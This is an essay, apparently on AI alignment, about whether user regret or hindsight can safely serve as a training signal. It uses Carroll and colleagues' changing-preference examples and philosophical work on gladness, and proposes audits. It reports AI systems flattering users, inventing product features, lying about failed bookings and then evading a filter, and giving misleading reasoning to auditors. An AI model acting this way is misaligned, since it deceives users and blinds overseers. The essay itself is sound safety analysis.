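These models learned from simulated approval, so the experiments don't show what training on regret would produce. They also didn't test reassurance after a bad decision, shifting blame or lasting changes in values. But they do show that a model can learn to influence the people who supply its feedback, even if no one intends it to. Evidence from 2025 is consistent with this. OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users, and a shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings invented product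 features.

It is less clear whether the problem is growing in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues found that, among the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. They can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, people came to trust them more, or different people were giving ratings.

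### Which self should judge?

If a system can change what people value, asking whether they regret the result may not reveal whether the system helped them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is content with it, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

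Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov decision process, a model in which a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) instead has a set of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation.

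The score for a series of *H* steps is then

$$R_{\theta}(s_0,a_0) + R_{\theta}(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the situation at step *t*, counting from zero, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action. Someone must decide which θ to use. Developers could score every step by the person's initial state θ<sub>0</sub>, by their state at the time θ<sub>t</sub>, or by their final state θ<sub>H</sub>.

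The choice matters for Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Each day a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self. The usual Bob gives 10 points to a day without the content and −100 to a day with it. The believing Bob gives −100 to a day without it and 100 to a day with it. Over three days, the totals are:

| Who judges | Never show it | Always show it |
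|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Only the initial Bob would want the system to leave him alone. If each day is judged by the Bob who begins it, converting him is better as long as at least three days count. Even if the usual Bob objected more strongly and gave the first day −1,000 points, converting him would still be better after 13 days. If the final Bob is the judge, converting him is better even when the system has only one day, because he already approves by the end of it.

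When Bob is asked afterwards whether he has regrets, he answers with the preferences he has by then. If three days of conspiracy content have made him a believer, he has no regrets, because he would rate no other three days higher. The same is true if he spends three ordinary days and remains his usual self. A system that minimises his final regret therefore has no reason to leave him alone. If his usual self sometimes regretted staying up late online and the believer never did, the system would minimise regret by converting him.

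Defenders of judging each day separately could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. That assumes his 100 points as a believer measure the same thing as his 10 points before, which is hard to establish. The earlier and later Bob would also each have an incentive to exaggerate his score so that the system favored him.

The initial self isn't always the right judge either. If Bob starts as a believer, a system that serves his initial self will keep him a believer, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial self will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he hates it.

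We also can't decide whom to trust from the rewards alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she will feel energised and be glad of the nudge. Carroll and colleagues give her the same rewards as Bob. Many people would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, so they must be relying on something other than the rewards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. Each either allows influence that seems undesirable or is often too cautious to be useful.

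| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The initial self | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| The self at each moment | Converts Bob, given three days |
| The final self | Converts Bob in one day |
| The self the person would have been at each moment without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| The self at each moment, but the system may not change how the person develops | Rarely does anything, and never nudges Diana |
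| The current self, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, which attracts people now and costs their trust later |
| One self that developers treat as correct | Converts Bob if developers choose the believer |
| Every possible self, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Leaves Bob alone, but Diana too |

They conclude that developers must either accept a very cautious system or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. The later experiments with simulated users support their worry about manipulation but didn't test a way to choose among the eight rules.

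### "I'll be glad I did it"

One might still ask what is wrong with converting Bob if he ends up glad. People often use later gladness to justify a decision. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

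1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad that I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
2. If I expect to reasonably prefer something later, when I will be at least as well informed and as good a judge as I am now, then I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The conditions in the first step rule out some manipulation. Harman imagines a drug that warps people's perceptions, so that they make terrible choices and are happy with them. They would be glad they had taken it, but their gladness would be unreasonable. Bob's case probably fails the conditions too, since his gladness depends on false beliefs.

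Harman's main objection is to the second step. A 14-year-old girl is deciding whether to have a child. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that she didn't wait, yet her life would go much better if she waited. She can't later wish that she had waited and still had the same child, because a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been a different person (Parfit, 1984, *Reasons and Persons*). But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will make her glad.

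A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs. If someone knows that better evidence will lead them to believe something tomorrow, they have good reason to believe it today, because the truth doesn't change in the meantime. But the preferences that are reasonable for someone can change when they come to love particular people.

Harman also applies her objection to parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and are later glad they declined. This case is more controversial because she assumes the child would be better off hearing, and some deaf people reject that assumption. The case of the girl alone is enough to refute the second step.

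If the girl waits, she will probably be glad about that too, because she will love the child she has later. Parfit gives a simpler example in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). He stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. But he might never have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret proved that an evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible.

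Parfit suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read *King Lear*, then reading gives him the better evening. This works for choosing how to spend an evening but can fail for larger decisions. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely afford them. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she had one, she would love the child and be intensely glad she had it, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent. Mary still shouldn't have another child. Parfit was asking what would be better for one person, while Mary's decision also affects her four children. But a chatbot that advises her has to consider them too.

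Later love can also make a wrong decision impossible to regret. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) argues that loving someone commits people to affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist. A young mother who loves her child can't regret her decision to conceive, but this doesn't make it the right decision. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives another example in *The View from Here*, his review of Wallace's book in the London Review of Books. A friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, and the flight you miss crashes. You can't wish that the friend had kept the promise, but the friend still shouldn't have broken it.

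Bernard Williams thought that Gauguin's success could justify his decision to leave his family, at least for Gauguin himself. Wallace disagrees and thinks Gauguin should feel torn about leaving, because the family he wronged still has a claim against him. Wallace takes the argument much further, suggesting that love for someone might commit us to affirming a war that brought their ancestors together. Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests a limit on how far back affirmation reaches.

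Suppose a dating service run by a learning system rushes couples into marriage. Those who have children may truthfully say they don't regret it, because they love their children. Their answers are weak evidence about whether the service should rush the next couple.

### The case for trusting the later self

But the later self often knows more. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and can also change what they care about. If she is right, someone who predicts that they will regret having a child has little basis for the prediction, and letting the earlier self decide would mean relying on the self who knows less.

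Experience can improve people's judgment, which is a good reason not to simply protect their original preferences. Someone who dreads moving to a new city, hates the first month and then comes to love it is a better judge of the city at the end of the year than at the beginning. A system that always followed people's earlier preferences would recommend staying at home. It would also try to preserve prejudices that people would lose if they met the neighbours they feared.

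But the later self has usually lived only one of the two lives. A mother knows what raising her children is like, but not what the same years would have been like without them. Her judgement may also have changed because she learned something, became attached to her children, or persuaded herself that she chose well since she can't undo the choice. Her experience gives her later judgement more authority only where the change came from learning.

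In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that it is possible to imagine parenthood in advance. She adds that even if it were impossible, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others say about the value of the experience. She considers the objection that this testimony is unreliable because parents are influenced by being glad that their children exist.

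A system could partly avoid this problem by asking people who have already made a choice what happened to them, instead of whether they are glad they made it. Parents can report how much they sleep, how often they see their friends and which parts of family life surprised them. Someone deciding whether to have a child can then weigh these reports using their own values.

Harman thinks later gladness is still useful evidence in most cases. In her example, she would be glad she had worked on her paper because that was the better choice. Gladness stops being good evidence when it is unreasonable, results from misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A system could check for each of these before learning from someone's lack of regret.

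People's gladness or regret about a choice is informative because it usually depends on how good the choice was. Once a chatbot is rewarded for making people glad, its efforts to please them also affect how they feel. The more those efforts succeed, the weaker gladness becomes as evidence that people chose well.

### Asking several selves

One way to limit manipulation is to require approval from more than one of a person's possible selves. The strictest rule would require every possible self to do at least as well as it would without the system. This would protect Bob, but it would also prevent Diana's trainer from nudging her.

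A less strict rule would be to ask people in advance what kinds of influence they want. Diana might sign up for nudges when she has plenty of energy, knowing she will resent them later, while Bob would not sign up to become a conspiracy theorist. Their answers would provide information that is missing from the rewards. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express whether someone wants their preferences to change.

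Consent should expire, because people can legitimately change their minds. Alice could ask the assistant to refuse junk food for a month, after which it would ask her again. During that month it could remind her of her reasons for asking, but it shouldn't try to make her more or less worried about her health to get a particular answer.

Developers can also compare people who made different choices. Harman discusses the principle that someone should do something if they would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. None of the cases above is a counterexample. If people who send harsh messages mostly regret it, and people who delete similar drafts are mostly glad they did, both groups' reactions favour deleting the draft. If both groups are glad, as with Parfit's two evenings, a lack of regret doesn't favour either choice.

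This principle may have exceptions, since Harman leaves open whether someone could develop a reasonable aversion to a choice that really was best. People who send messages also differ from those who delete them, so developers would need to compare similar people and similar drafts. But the comparison would at least stop a system from treating one group's contentment as proof that the group chose well.

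### Using outside judges

An outsider may notice manipulation that the user doesn't. Williams and colleagues tested this by having a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it worked well in every setting. When it removed conversations in which the booking chatbot lied, the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the second model was worse at recognising as harmful.

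Standard safety training helped even less. Adding large amounts of it did little to stop the models from encouraging harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems. But it improved their scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so developers who relied on those tests might have thought they had solved the problem.

Reading a model's stated reasoning isn't a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had a manipulative model reason before it answered, its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor who accepted these explanations would have approved some of the worst conversations.

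Outside judges are more useful when they can check facts. For the booking chatbot, a program could compare each conversation with the record of failed bookings and penalise any failure the chatbot didn't mention. This would catch both the lie and the sudden concern about the weather. But no record can settle whether someone should end a friendship, and an outsider who tries may impose their own values, as Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would have done by confidently condemning him for helping Jim escape slavery.

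### Simulating hindsight without changing the person

Simulated hindsight, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, removes the system's incentive to exaggerate how well a purchase will turn out, but the system still has an incentive to change what the customer wants.

Suppose a customer wants a quiet dishwasher, but the shop makes more money from a loud, fast one. A chatbot could persuade the customer that speed matters more. The simulator would correctly predict that the dishwasher will be loud and fast, and a judge using the customer's new preferences would be satisfied. The value of the outcome in Liang and colleagues' formula still depends on the customer's state of mind after the conversation.

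Before a conversation, developers could ask customers what they want, then judge the result against those answers. This would be sensible for someone buying a dishwasher, as long as they could revise their answers after learning a relevant fact. It would work less well for someone who talks to a chatbot about their life every day for five years, because their original answers will become outdated and the chatbot may have influenced every later version.

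### Auditing with regret instead of training on it

Regret is safer as a way of checking a system than as a reward. Keeping reports of regret out of training removes the direct incentive to suppress them. For example, the users who returned to Claude to complain about messages they had sent revealed a problem that high approval elsewhere had hidden.

An audit can miss harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot treats 98% of its users well, and 10% of those users regret something it helped them do. It manipulates the other 2%, and 60% of them have such regrets. Overall, 11% of users have such regrets, only one point more than if the chatbot had treated everyone well. Developers should therefore look for groups with unusually high regret and read some of their conversations, with permission.

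Auditors also have to look for harm that nobody regrets, such as when Claude encouraged some users to believe conspiracy theories. In these cases they need to check what the chatbot said, because users will answer favourably if asked how they feel.

Regret reports can become misleading even if they are kept out of the training data. If a company tests fifty versions of a chatbot and releases the one whose users report the least regret, it may select the version that is best at reassuring people. This selection favors reassurance less strongly than training on every report would. The company could reduce the problem by using regret only to reject versions that cause unusually large amounts of it, and by changing the questions between audits.

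### Combining regret with other evidence

Adding more signals helps only if the system can't influence all of them in the same way. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for immediate approval, low regret and continued use. A chatbot that flatters people and tells them nothing is their fault could score well on all three. Averaging the signals would make the result look more reliable, but it would still reward the same behavior.

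A better signal would include evidence that the chatbot can't change by talking to the user. For a purchase, this might be the price list and whether the product met the requirements the customer gave beforehand. For a message, willing recipients could say how it affected them. Developers could treat low regret as a good sign only when such evidence supports it, and investigate when the evidence conflicts with it.

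The questions should also cover longer periods. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug and giving them a lifetime's supply. Every morning they will have an intense desire for another dose. Neither the drug nor the desire is pleasant, and neither is painful if they take the dose promptly. A system that added up satisfied desires would count this as a great benefit, but the person would always regret having become addicted. Someone could likewise be satisfied with an app every evening and still wish they had never installed it. Asking "Do you regret how much you used this app over the past year?" could reveal regret that daily ratings had missed.

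Premise 5 is therefore most plausible when a chatbot gives narrow advice, people soon see the result, and someone can check it independently, as when a recommended television lacks a promised feature. It is least plausible for an AI companion that a lonely person talks to every night. The companion can influence what that person believes, whom they blame and what they want from life. If training also rewards the companion when the person reports no regret, their contentment is poor evidence that it has been good for them.
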